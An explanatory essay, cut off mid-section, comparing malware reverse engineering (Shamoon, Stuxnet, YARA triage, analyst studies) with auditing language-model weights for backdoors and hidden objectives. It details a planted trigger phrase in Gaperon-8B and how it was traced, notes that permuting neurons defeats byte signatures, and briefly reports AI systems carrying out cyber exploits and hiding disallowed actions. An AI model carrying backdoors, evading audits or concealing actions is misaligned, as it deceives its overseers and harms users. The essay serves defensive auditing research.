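# What malware reverse engineering can teach the auditing of AI model weights

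## Compiled programs, model weights and the search for hidden purposes

Malware is software written to harm the people whose computers it runs on. Analysts at antivirus companies, security consultancies and government agencies reverse engineer it every day, which means working out what a program does from the finished program alone. They receive a binary, which contains machine instructions but not the names and comments of the source code. They cannot ask its authors what it does, and many authors deliberately make their malware hard to read.

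Auditors of AI models now face a similar task. They receive a language model as a file of weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a neural network computes. The weights may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a particular input or condition called the trigger. They may also contain a hidden objective, a goal that the model pursues across many situations and does not disclose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks from their internal parts, have often described their work as reverse engineering. How much the comparison helps an auditor depends on what each kind of file contains and what an analyst can see in it.

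### What a compiler throws away

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor. The translation drops whatever the processor does not need. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tools for recovering source code, reports that compilation loses variable names, custom data structures, class hierarchies and the familiar shapes of loops and branches. An optimising compiler also rearranges the logic for speed. It may copy a short function into every place that calls it, replace a loop with repeated instructions, or delete code that can never affect the result. Many different source programs can compile to the same instructions, so nobody can recover the original with certainty. Analysts settle for readable code that behaves the same way.

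Most developers strip the software they ship, which means deleting the symbol table that pairs each function's address with its name. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows the effect on what looks like part of a database. Before stripping, the functions have names such as deadlock_search and change_victim. Afterwards, the analyst sees placeholders such as sub_FFB80, which record only an address.

Three tools make up for some of this. A disassembler turns the bytes of the file back into assembly language, one line per instruction, which is fairly easy. A decompiler produces readable code resembling the source. According to Kohli and colleagues, a classical decompiler lifts the instructions into an intermediate form, traces how data and control move through the program, and then uses rules of thumb to infer types and rebuild the "if" and "while" statements. The output preserves the program's behaviour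 well, though it is often hard to read and contains small errors. In an example from *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021), a compiler adds one byte of padding after an array to keep the data aligned, and the decompiler, which cannot tell padding from data, counts that byte as part of the array. A third kind of tool guesses some of the lost names. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes tools that label a variable "source" or "destination" from its place in a call to strcpy, the standard function for copying text.

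Disassemblers and decompilers are used for static analysis, the study of a binary or weight file without running it. In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the program or model in a controlled setting and observes what it does. A debugger, which is a dynamic analysis tool, can pause a program at a chosen instruction (a breakpoint) so that the analyst can read the memory and the call stack, the chain of function calls that led to that point.

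### What training leaves in a file of weights

The example here is Gaperon-8B, an English and French language model with eight billion weights. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each one. Thirty-two layers update these lists in turn. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP, made of simple units called neurons, transforms the list at each position. Both add their results to the existing lists. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine which token comes next. The intermediate values a network computes while processing an input are called its activations, and they change with every input while the weights stay the same.

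A file of model weights never had any names to strip. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions, and no programmer decides what a given neuron is for. A malware analyst recovers distinctions that a person once drew, but an interpretability researcher first has to show that there are distinctions to recover. The field calls such a distinction a "feature", which usually means a meaningful property of the input, such as "this text is French", that the network encodes as a direction in the space of its activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2022) found this definition unsatisfactory because it excludes any feature that people do not understand. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation can be broken down, though he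 conceded that this definition is fuzzier.

To find features, researchers can use a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations at some layer and estimates, for example, the probability that the text is French. They train it on labelled examples, so it detects only what they thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then name each direction based on which texts activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that both tools are themselves products of training. A decompiler applies fixed rules to the program itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates the network and introduces errors of its own.

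### A date check and a trigger phrase

Take an invented Windows program that deletes files if the year is 2012 or later. The bytes in the file are on the left, and the disassembler's rendering is on the right:

```
0F B7 45 F0       movzx  eax, word ptr [ebp-10h]
3D DC 07 00 00    cmp    eax, 7DCh
72 05             jb     short loc_401072
E8 ...            call   sub_401A20
```

The program loads the current year, compares it with 7DC (2012 in hexadecimal), and skips the next instruction if the year is lower. Otherwise it calls a function. A decompiler would condense the four lines into something like `if (time.wYear >= 2012) sub_401A20();`. The function's name is gone, but inside it the analyst will find a call to the Windows routine for deleting files. The names of such routines usually survive stripping, because Windows uses them to connect the program to its libraries. To confirm this,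 the analyst can set the clock of an isolated machine to 2013, or change the number being compared in a debugger, and watch the program delete the files.

Shamoon, a program that destroyed data at companies in the Middle East in 2012, had a check of this kind. *Shamoon The Wiper*, published on the antivirus company Kaspersky's Securelist site, reports that the date in the destructive module exactly matched the time at which a hacker group said it would strike the oil company Saudi Aramco. A separate module could receive a new date from the attackers and write it to a file. Unit 42's *shamoon 3 targets oil gas organization* describes a later version that also has a fixed time, 23:51 on 7 December 2017, and a file that can override it.

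Gaperon-8B contains the counterpart. Its developers planted a trigger of three Latin words, nine tokens in all, during training. When an English prompt ends with those words, the model continues in French, and it does so 98.9 per cent of the time. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced how this works by a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its activations. They ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, and the output went back to English. Then they repeated the noisy run with a single saved activation pasted in, and measured how far the output moved back towards French:

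$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $LD$ is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English tokens. A component with high recovery accounts for much of the effect.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger words into the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for only 20 to 25 per cent. The signal stays at that position through layers 8 to 30, and the MLP in the final layer, which accounts for 62 per cent of the effect, then turns it into French. From layer 17 to layer 26, probes trained on ordinary French and English classify the text as English. Corrupting the last position at any layer still stops the switch to French, so the signal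 is present in those layers too. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that it travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. They add that this direction is poorly defined in those layers, so the interventions are better evidence than the geometry.

| | Date check in a binary | Trigger phrase in Gaperon-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Deletes files | Continues English text in French |
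| Condition | Year is 2012 or later | Prompt ends with three Latin words |
| Location of the condition | One comparison with a visible constant | Small contributions from many attention heads |
| Location of the behaviour | A function of its own | Parts that also produce ordinary French |
| Confirmation | Change the date and watch | Swap activations between runs and measure the scores |

The third row matters most to an auditor. Anyone who disassembles the program can read the number 2012 in it, but the Latin phrase isn't written anywhere in Gaperon's weights. Its tokens are ordinary vocabulary entries, and only the joint effect of many weights distinguishes them from other tokens. Kulumba and colleagues knew the phrase from the start, and all their measurements relied on it.

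The difference in the fourth row also makes removal harder. Shamoon carried its wiper as a separate module, but *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found, in models of three sizes, that some of the attention heads that respond to such triggers also process ordinary French or German. An auditor who disabled those heads would damage normal use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the same family of models, reasoning that a rare trigger may have its own feature direction even where probes miss it.

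### Three things called intent

People who ask what a suspicious program or model is "for" may be asking what it does, when it does it, or what its maker wanted. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the Shamoon malware.

The code clearly shows that Shamoon fills files with the first 1,024 bytes of a photograph of a burning US flag, then overwrites the start of the disk so that the computer cannot boot. The date check that determines when it does this is faulty. eWeek's *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company* quotes the Kaspersky researcher Dmitry Tarakanov, who found that the program would treat February 2013 as earlier than August 2012, apparently because it compares the months without regard to the year. The program follows this faulty check, whatever its author intended.

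Mistakes are some of the best evidence of what a program's maker wanted. One Shamoon module was supposed to run any program that the attackers sent it. The author typed a capital S where the code needed a lowercase one, so the module fails to save the file, and Shamoon cannot run other programs. The author clearly wanted an ability that the program lacks. The motive behind the whole operation is harder to infer from the code. Securelist took the flag as a sign of a possibly political aim, and would not confirm that Shamoon was the weapon used against Saudi Aramco.

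The same questions have separate answers for Gaperon. Its backdoor makes the model switch to French, which is harmless. Other orderings of the planted three-word phrase also trigger the switch. Kulumba and colleagues tried all six orders, and five worked at least 96 per cent of the time, while the full reversal worked 69.8 per cent of the time. The developers meant the backdoor as a safe object for research, and outsiders know this because the developers published their purpose. The weights would look the same if someone had planted the phrase as a prank or as a rehearsal for something worse.

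Trained models may have objectives that nobody intended, a possibility malware analysts rarely have to consider. When a program departs from its author's wishes, the cause is normally a bug, which does not pursue a goal. Training keeps whatever weights score well, and those weights may amount to a goal that the developer never chose and would have rejected. Unwanted behaviour is already a practical problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude (Anthropic's model) and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. He gives this as a reason for his team at Anthropic to work on root causes. These incidents do not show that a model has a lasting hidden objective, since a quirk of the situation might explain each of them. Unintended objectives would also be harder to search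 for than malicious code. A malware analyst can ask what a criminal or an intelligence service would want from a program and look for code that delivers it, but an auditor cannot infer an unintended objective from the developer's stated wishes.

### Olah's analogy

Olah set out the comparison between the two fields as a table of correspondences:

| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
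| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters (the weights) |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

Olah uses this comparison to answer an old worry about whether networks can be understood at all. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can learn what a network does by trying them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^45 different sequences of nine tokens, the length of Gaperon's trigger. Olah points out that ordinary programs also accept astronomically many inputs, yet people can understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. Weights are a finite description too. Eight billion numbers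 is a lot, but far fewer than 10^45, and reverse engineers have eventually made sense of very large programs such as operating systems.

Olah once found it attractive to consider only realistic inputs, which are far fewer, but came to think that even these vary in too many ways. This restriction is even less suitable for auditing, because whoever plants a trigger will choose something that ordinary inputs do not contain.

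The argument shows that a route exists, but Olah acknowledges that following it depends on being able to read the description. He observes that a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing until one knows what x and y are. A reverse engineer must first divide the memory into variables and then work out what each one represents. Processors handle data in whole bytes, so programs tend to store one thing per byte, which makes the variables easier to separate. Something similar happens in networks when a feature lines up with a single neuron. But many neurons are "polysemantic", responding to several things that seem unrelated, so they don't provide the same natural divisions. Olah concluded that finding units that can be understood separately is arguably the central task of the field.

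### How a reverse engineer reads

Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked Itay Yona, a reverse engineer, how reverse engineers work, and published notes from the call as *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda had assumed that they aim to turn the whole program back into source code. Yona told him that this is rarely the goal and would be a massive waste of time. Binaries range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and analysts want to understand as much as possible while translating as few instructions as possible.

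Yona runs a program on many inputs to get a feel for it, forms hypotheses about how it works inside, and looks for inputs that would distinguish between them. He tries to think like the programmer, in terms of C rather than registers. In his experience, beginners follow every value from place to place, while experts work from the top down and go into detail only where it helps. Experts need the low-level knowledge too, but the common failure is never moving beyond it.

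Analysts often start from an unusual pattern, or motif. Suppose a large block of code does a lot of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most programs, and the image-handling code calls it. The call alone would be weak evidence of what the block does, but together with the arithmetic and what analysts know about image software, it makes it very likely that the block decompresses images. Analysts can also start from any point where the program must interact with the outside world. To find the serial-number check in Photoshop, for example, an analyst can set a breakpoint everywhere the program opens a pop-up window, enter a wrong number, see which breakpoint fires, and follow the call stack back to the check.

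Kulumba and colleagues did something similar with Gaperon, starting from an output they could recognise, French, and working back to the parts that produced it. Both searches need a known symptom. The Photoshop analyst has seen the pop-up, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective may have seen nothing odd. Malware has to call the operating system to delete a file or open a connection, which gives analysts a short list of places to watch. Auditors can't separate a language model's good and bad outputs this way, because both come from the same final scores.

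Yona is one practitioner, and his examples come from cracking software and finding vulnerabilities; field studies of malware analysts offer broader evidence. Some AI researchers have nonetheless reached a conclusion similar to his advice against reading everything. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to narrower problems with measurable results, because near-complete reverse engineering still felt "far out of reach". Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later.

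The notes also describe a big disanalogy with software, where representations are the easy part to work out. An analyst who knows that a program handles images knows roughly how it will store the height, width and pixels, because the formats are standard. In a network, finding out how anything is represented takes great effort and has to be done before any search for motifs.

In late 2026 several researchers argued that this gap is narrower than most of the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames much of the early evidence for tangled neurons on flawed architectures and weak tools. From a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges,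 Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a related model, which raised its average prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, held the permitted rise in error at the same 2.9 per cent and tested 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. So the parts may be individually readable while the amount of reading keeps growing. The error figures are also averages over ordinary text. A model could lose a backdoor altogether, or keep one, without moving such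 an average noticeably, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in the text that researchers measure it on.

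## How malware analysts order and divide their work

Malware analysts can't read everything either, because too many new files arrive. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports that the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7 per cent more than the year before. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies and found that most examine 5 to 20 samples (suspicious files) a week. Examining every file Kaspersky detects would take about 175,000 analysts working at 20 files a week each.

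Automated checks handle almost all files. In a process called triage, security companies first run the checks that use the fewest resources and pass on only the files those checks can't settle, so few files reach a person.

### One sample goes through triage

Suppose a client sends a security company a program from an office computer. It is a new build of the invented file-deleting program from the previous section. The only change is the year in the date check, which is now 2028 instead of 2012.

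The company's system first computes a hash, a short value calculated from every byte of the file, and looks it up in a list of known malware. This takes a fraction of a second and almost never flags a harmless file. But a change to a single byte produces a completely different hash. Changing the year from 2012 to 2028 alters one byte (DC becomes EC), so the file's hash no longer matches any on the list.

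Next the system compares the file with its signatures, which are patterns that identify a known piece or family of malware. Analysts write many of these in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. A simple rule for the invented program could look like this:

```
rule date_wiper
{
    strings:
        $check  = { 0F B7 45 ?? 3D ?? 07 00 00 72 05 E8 }
        $delete = "DeleteFileW"
    condition:
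        uint16(0) == 0x5A4D and all of them
}
```

The `$check` pattern is the machine code of the date check, from loading the year to the start of the call that deletes the files. Each `??` matches any byte. The one after `3D` stands for the lower byte of the year, so the rule covers every year from 1792 to 2047. The condition also requires the name `DeleteFileW`, a Windows routine for deleting files, and the two bytes that open every Windows program. The new build meets all these conditions, so the system can label and block it without anyone opening it.

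The rule is easy to break, because a compiler that put the year in a different register would produce different bytes. The rule could also flag harmless software, since plenty of programs compare a number with a constant and delete files. A careful analyst would add something rarer, such as an odd file name, and test the rule on a large collection of clean programs. Speed matters too, because a slow rule delays every scan. *What do malware analysts want from academia?* (Botacin, 2024) surveyed 21 professional analysts. Seventeen said they consider matching speed when they write signatures, though most of those put accuracy first.

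Now suppose the authors also packed the program, storing it in a compressed or encrypted form that unpacks only when the program runs. Neither pattern is visible in the file any more, so the rule doesn't match it. The system can still try to assign the sample to a family, a group of programs that share code or methods. One analyst in the study by Yong Wong and colleagues groups samples by how they communicate over the network. Another compares the lists of Windows functions that samples use, which stay fairly stable within a family. Analysts give members of known families a lower priority.

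Many variants of known malware get past this stage. Fourteen of 21 analysts told Yong Wong and colleagues that recognising variants was still hard. In a separate survey by Botacin, 11 of 21 analysts said they very often receive samples they recognise as variants of ones they have already analysed. When Botacin repeated the survey with 20 people recruited online, only 10 per cent said this happened very often, and another 60 per cent said it happened sometimes. Botacin could not confirm that the online respondents were malware analysts.

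If the sample fits no family, the system runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files the program writes, which settings it changes and which connections it opens. Of the 21 analysts interviewed by Yong Wong and colleagues, fifteen run a sample for less than five minutes and four let samples run for hours. Even at five minutes each, half a million files a day would occupy about 1,700 virtual machines around the clock. The invented program does nothing during its run, and would do nothing in a run of hours, because the sandbox's clock does not yet show 2028. Analysts sometimes move the clock forward, but at this point nobody knows that the program is waiting for a date.

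The sample now goes to a person.

| Stage | What it relies on | Time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash lookup | An identical file seen before | A fraction of a second | Any altered copy |
| Signature match | A known pattern in the file | Usually seconds at most | New or packed code |
| Family clustering | Resemblance to known samples | Varies; slow by hand | New families, disguised variants |
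| Sandbox run | Behaviour during the run | Usually under five minutes | Behaviour that waits for a trigger |
| Manual analysis | An expert's judgement | Hours to weeks | Code the expert wrongly skips |

### What the analyst does with the rest

The range of hours to weeks comes from *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked 16 experienced reverse engineers, five of whom worked on malware, to pick a program they had recently analysed and repeat the work on a shared screen. The researchers were surprised that people looking for malicious behaviour worked in much the same way as people looking for security flaws. Votipka and colleagues divide the process into three phases.

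In the overview, analysts find out roughly what the program can do. Fifteen of the 16 began by listing the pieces of text in the file and the API calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system and libraries. Malware analysts often have to unpack the file first, and many do this by running it and letting it unpack itself. For the invented program, the list would include a routine that deletes files and another that reads the clock.

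In the next stage, sub-component scanning, analysts skim the functions that looked promising for "beacons", telltale patterns like the motifs that the reverse engineer Itay Yona described. One analyst, looking at a program that hijacks computers, noticed the addresses of several popular websites, followed by calls that tried to connect to each of them and a check on whether any attempt had succeeded. He concluded that the program was testing whether it was online, because he had often seen malware do that. Numbers can also be beacons. For example, the MD5 hashing algorithm starts from fixed constants, so an analyst who finds one can search for it online and learn which algorithm the code uses.

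In focused experimentation, the analyst answers specific questions, usually by running the program. One analyst suspected that a piece of malware used the Blowfish cipher, and so downloaded a public version, ran both on a file of zeros and compared the results. For the invented program, the obvious experiment would be to move the clock to 2028. The answers suggest new places to scan, and the analyst alternates between scanning and experimenting until the job is done. Analysts read line by line only as a last resort, and Votipka and colleagues saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way.

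People who repeat a finished job may make it look tidier than it was. Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad, in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, argue that people are worse at recalling steps that led nowhere. They watched 12 analysts at a large company think aloud as they worked on an unfamiliar program. The program was supposed to unlock a device only for someone with the right password or a recent login, but it also unlocked for anyone who started it with more than five arguments. The analysts switched constantly between guessing, looking things up, renaming variables and testing their guesses, and the researchers found no clear phases.

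The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The program was small, so participants had little need for an overview, and the rules forbade running it, so they couldn't do the usual kind of experiment. Eleven of the 12 said they would have liked to use dynamic analysis. The three phases probably describe kinds of work more accurately than they describe their order.

Only four of the 12 found the flaw within two hours, although all 12 had at least two years of experience and knew there might be a way past the checks. Talking while working may have slowed them down, and most were somewhat out of practice with the software they had to use. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a short audit that found nothing.

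In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues measured what experts do differently from novices. They had 72 people solve two small puzzles on a website that blurred the whole program except for one basic block, a run of instructions with no branches inside it. The 33 experts took 92 minutes on average, and the 39 novices took 340. Part of this gap comes from the study's use of solution time to decide who counted as an expert.

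What people read is more informative. The two programs had 155 blocks, 94 of which mattered for the solution. The median expert left 24 blocks unopened, and the median novice left 6. Experts also dismissed 22 per cent of blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7 per cent for novices. These results partly support Yona's advice against reading everything. But the median expert still opened 131 of the 155 blocks, and in the larger program experts spent about the same share of their time on irrelevant functions as novices did (8.3 against 8.6 per cent).

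Most of the experts did not start with an overview. After 30 per cent of their time, only 36 per cent of them had seen 70 per cent of the code, compared with 69 per cent of the novices. The five fastest experts worked through the code at a steady pace. Mantovani and colleagues expect an overview to be more useful in large programs. The blurring may also have discouraged overviews, since participants had to move the mouse to see each block.

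### Tools that analysts adopt and tools they ignore

All 16 of the reverse engineers studied by Votipka and colleagues preferred tools that connect each result to a specific place in the code. Fifteen listed a program's text strings inside a disassembler, where a few clicks lead to the instructions that use them. None used the command-line tool that prints the same strings without that link. They also liked anything that made code easier to read, and fourteen renamed variables as they worked, replacing the names that the compiler had removed.

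Analysts put up with a tool's errors if they understand them. One participant spent most of his time in a decompiler, even though his friends considered this a mistake. He argued that the decompiler "is only wrong in specific ways", so when it showed him an infinite loop that made no sense, he decided the tool was wrong and checked the disassembly.

Many tools from academic research never reach working analysts. Botacin asked analysts how they find behaviour that a program shows only under certain conditions. Researchers have published several automated methods for this, such as symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would lead to a given point in the code. A third of the analysts had used symbolic execution at least once, but 90 per cent had searched by hand, and according to Botacin no commercial sandbox includes such methods. Nobody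 in either survey used a fully automated process. One respondent wrote: "I like automation, but I don't trust it. I recheck everything." The usual complaints were that analysts could not configure sandboxes in enough detail and that sandboxes recorded what the malware did without showing how it did it.

Botacin ran both surveys in 2023, so they don't cover how analysts use current AI agents. Adoption also doesn't prove that a tool works well, since analysts may ignore good tools out of habit, and Votipka and colleagues did not measure whether popular tools led to better results. But the reasons analysts gave should worry anyone who builds tools for auditing models. If a detector reports only an 80 per cent chance of a backdoor, the auditor has no evidence to recheck. The detector would be more useful if it also supplied the prompts or activations behind that figure.

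### Who does what

Yong Wong and colleagues sorted their analysts into three tiers by what they extract from a sample. Each tier builds on the one below it.

| Tier | Analysts | What they extract | Common workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Hashes, internet addresses and domain names | Pull text from a program, or run a document, then block what turns up |
| 2 | 12 | Traces on the computer and network; the attackers' tools | Run the sample, then write signatures for its behaviour; or mostly read the code, then write a report |
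| 3 | 7 | The attackers' methods | Run the sample and read its code to connect the stages of an attack; or also imitate an infected computer to collect information from the attackers' servers |

One of the 21 analysts could not be placed, and two followed none of the five workflows in the last column. The paper mentions six objectives but defines only five: blocking known threats, extracting malicious behaviour, labelling families, writing reports and tracking attackers' methods.

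Analysts pass a sample to a higher tier when it proves too difficult. One tier 2 analyst said his team receives samples that need unpacking or more than basic text extraction. Tier 3 analysts often pass their findings to threat intelligence teams, who compare attacks and try to work out which come from the same group. Within a tier, analysts mostly work alone. In Botacin's survey, 16 of the 21 respondents belonged to a team but analysed their samples individually.

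Analysts' work also depends on the kind of organisation they work for. Antivirus companies collect samples from their customers and turn what they learn into signatures. Incident responders arrive after a break-in, search the client's computers and send what they find to analysts in their own company. Responders care about who was attacked and how, which someone writing a detection rule can often ignore. Sharing services such as VirusTotal collect files from many sources. Seven of the tier 2 analysts use these services to find files related to a sample, so that their signatures will cover more than the file a client sent.

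There is less evidence about government teams. Botacin's respondents included the leader of a government response team and a threat hunter at an intelligence agency, which is too few to generalise from. Botacin notes that public response teams tend to be freer to share samples than antivirus companies, some of which forbid their analysts to upload files to public sandboxes. Sharing can also alert the attackers. Two of the analysts Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed would not let malware connect to the internet during an investigation, because its owners might trace the connection back to the analysts' company.

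Signatures justify all this expert time. An analyst may need weeks to understand a program, but the resulting rule can be as short as the one above, and every computer that receives it can apply it at once, even if its owner doesn't know the malware exists. This works because attackers reuse code against many victims and antivirus products already have a way to deliver updates. The protection can be brief, since one analyst told Yong Wong and colleagues that malware is often active for only hours, or days at most, which is why he worked only on new samples. Signatures that describe behaviour stay useful longer than lists of hashes, which attackers can evade by changing a single byte.

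### The same stages for models

Hash lookup works just as well for weights. An auditor can use it to confirm that a file is identical to a release that someone has already examined. As with malware, the lookup fails after any change to the file, including changes from further training.

Signatures based on bytes do not carry over. Further training shifts numbers throughout the file, so an auditor can't count on any fixed sequence surviving. Someone who wants to disguise a model doesn't even have to train it. In its simplest form, an MLP multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a function $\sigma$ to each neuron separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$. If $P$ is a matrix that rearranges the neurons, then

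$$W_2P^{\top}\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

The rearranged model stores its numbers in a different order but computes the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences. A layer of 20 neurons can be arranged in more than two quintillion ways, and real layers have thousands of neurons.

A signature based on behaviour is more promising. A tester can recognise a copy of Gaperon-8B by trying its Latin trigger phrase. The test takes seconds, requires no knowledge of the model's internals, and works on retrained copies as long as the backdoor survives. So one auditor's discovery could protect other users, as it does with malware. But somebody has to discover the trigger first, and an attacker can evade the test by planting a different phrase in the next model.

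Testers can observe a model much as analysts observe a program in a sandbox, particularly if the model works as an agent. They can record every file it opens and every command it runs. They learn nothing about a backdoor from a run that never includes its trigger, and sandboxing malware has the same limit. Screening a large collection of models for unknown triggers is harder, and researchers have used other methods for it.

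The analysts' initial overview is harder to reproduce for model weights. Nearly all the analysts in the study by Votipka and colleagues began with a list of the program's text and API calls, and a file of weights contains no such list. The closest substitute is a sparse autoencoder's list of features, but the features' names are guesses.

Many published models are retrained versions of a few base models, and their publishers often state which one they used, so an auditor may not have to reconstruct a family tree as malware analysts do. But the tree is less useful to the auditor, because a program in a malware family is almost certainly malicious, whereas somebody may have added a backdoor to only one of two models with the same ancestor.

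Most of all, auditors lack an established, shared catalogue of malicious models found in real use. Researchers plant backdoors in models, as Gaperon's developers did, and these models are useful for testing detectors, but they contain only what researchers thought to plant. Malware analysts learn their beacons from years of working with real attacks. Fifteen of the 16 reverse engineers in the study by Votipka and colleagues formed ideas about a program by comparing it with earlier ones, but auditors have few confirmed cases to compare with a suspicious model.

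A public catalogue would also carry a risk that malware signatures mostly don't. The YARA rule above doesn't help an attacker, but a published trigger would let anyone activate the backdoor in every copy of the model still in use. The catalogue's maintainers might have to withhold triggers until users had replaced the affected models, much as security researchers often keep the details of a software flaw private until the maker has fixed it.

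## How analysts worked out what Stuxnet was for

Malware analysts sometimes have no earlier cases to compare against either. In the summer of 2010 they found Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) unlike anything in their collections. Its makers wanted to damage the centrifuges that enrich uranium at Natanz in Iran. Analysts took about five months to identify the kind of machine it attacks and another year to match the code exactly to the plant. Much of the delay came from numbers in the code that they couldn't interpret until they had facts from other fields.

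### From crashing computers to industrial controllers

The case began with a customer in Iran whose computers kept crashing. In Eugene Kaspersky's interview *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011), Sergey Ulasen, then at the small Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda, recalls that he blamed a Windows misconfiguration or a conflict between programs until he heard that freshly installed computers on the same network had the same problem. VirusBlokAda identified the malware on 17 June 2010 but lacked the resources to analyse it fully.

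Early reports dealt mostly with how Stuxnet spread. It used a previously unknown flaw in the way Windows displays shortcut icons, so opening an infected USB stick in a file browser was enough to infect a computer. Frank Boldewin, an independent researcher, noticed that Stuxnet searched for WinCC, Siemens software for monitoring industrial plants. Krebs on Security's *Experts Warn of New Windows Shortcut Flaw* (2010) quotes his view that it "was made for espionage", and the antivirus company F-Secure also called it an espionage attack. The guess was reasonable because monitoring software holds data worth stealing and nobody had yet reported code in Stuxnet that acted on machinery.

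On 6 August the US security company Symantec reported that Stuxnet could place instructions on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as valves and motors, and then hide them. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, which went through five versions between September 2010 and February 2011, explains how Stuxnet hides the instructions. Engineers program Siemens controllers from a Windows computer, and a single library file handles the communication between the two. Stuxnet replaces this file with its own version, which passes calls to 93 of the library's 109 functions on to the original and intercepts calls to the other 16. When an engineer asks to see an infected block of code, the false library returns a clean copy.

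Ralph Langner, a German control-system engineer, was studying the same code with two colleagues. His *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (2017) reprints an email of 27 August 2010 in which he argued that Stuxnet was meant for sabotage, partly because it infected controllers even at sites without WinCC. In his laboratory, Stuxnet sent a test controller a few queries and then stopped. An ordinary sandbox would have recorded only those queries. His team used a debugger to make Stuxnet behave as if it had reached the right target, and it began loading its own program onto the controller.

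The attack code was encrypted, but Stuxnet had to decrypt it before loading it, so the key was in the file too. (Malware writers can avoid this by deriving the key from the target computer.) Langner's team rewrote the decryption routine, ran the decrypted code through a decompiler, and spent hours or days turning each function into readable pseudocode by hand.

On 16 September Langner published part of the code and his hypothesis that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. The locations of the infections supported him. By the end of that month Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran. But he was wrong about the site. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm mystery*, from 24 September, reports that he favoured the Bushehr power station. He reasoned that Bushehr was valuable enough to justify the expense, used Siemens equipment, and had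 Russian contractors coming and going with USB sticks.

Frank Rieger, a researcher at a Berlin encryption firm, thought Natanz was the more likely target. He argued that the code seemed designed to take over many identical units, which suited a hall of centrifuges better than a reactor. He also argued that date limits in the code pointed to an attack before July 2009, but this was weaker, because Symantec later found waves of infection from March to May 2010. Still, Natanz, which he inferred from the structure of the program, was a better guess than the Bushehr reactor, which came from asking what an attacker would want. *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (Schneier, 2010) called the account of a government attack on Bushehr "almost entirely speculation", which was fair in early October.

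### What the numbers referred to

By then Symantec knew that Stuxnet looked for a particular Siemens controller with a particular network module. It did not know what equipment the controller was supposed to run. In simplified form, the full conditions are:

```
infect the controller if
    its model is 6ES7-315-2
    its network module is a CP 342-5
    7050h and 9500h occur at least 33 times in all in its settings

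attack if
    the connected devices have run at 807 to 1,210 Hz
    for about 13 days
```

Symantec asked the public for help, and a Dutch expert in Profibus replied. Profibus is a network that connects controllers to the devices in a plant, and the organisation behind it assigns an identification number to each type of device. The number 7050h (the h marks hexadecimal) belongs to a device made by Fararo Paya in Tehran, and 9500h to one made by Vacon in Finland. Both devices are frequency converters, which are power supplies that set the speed of a motor.

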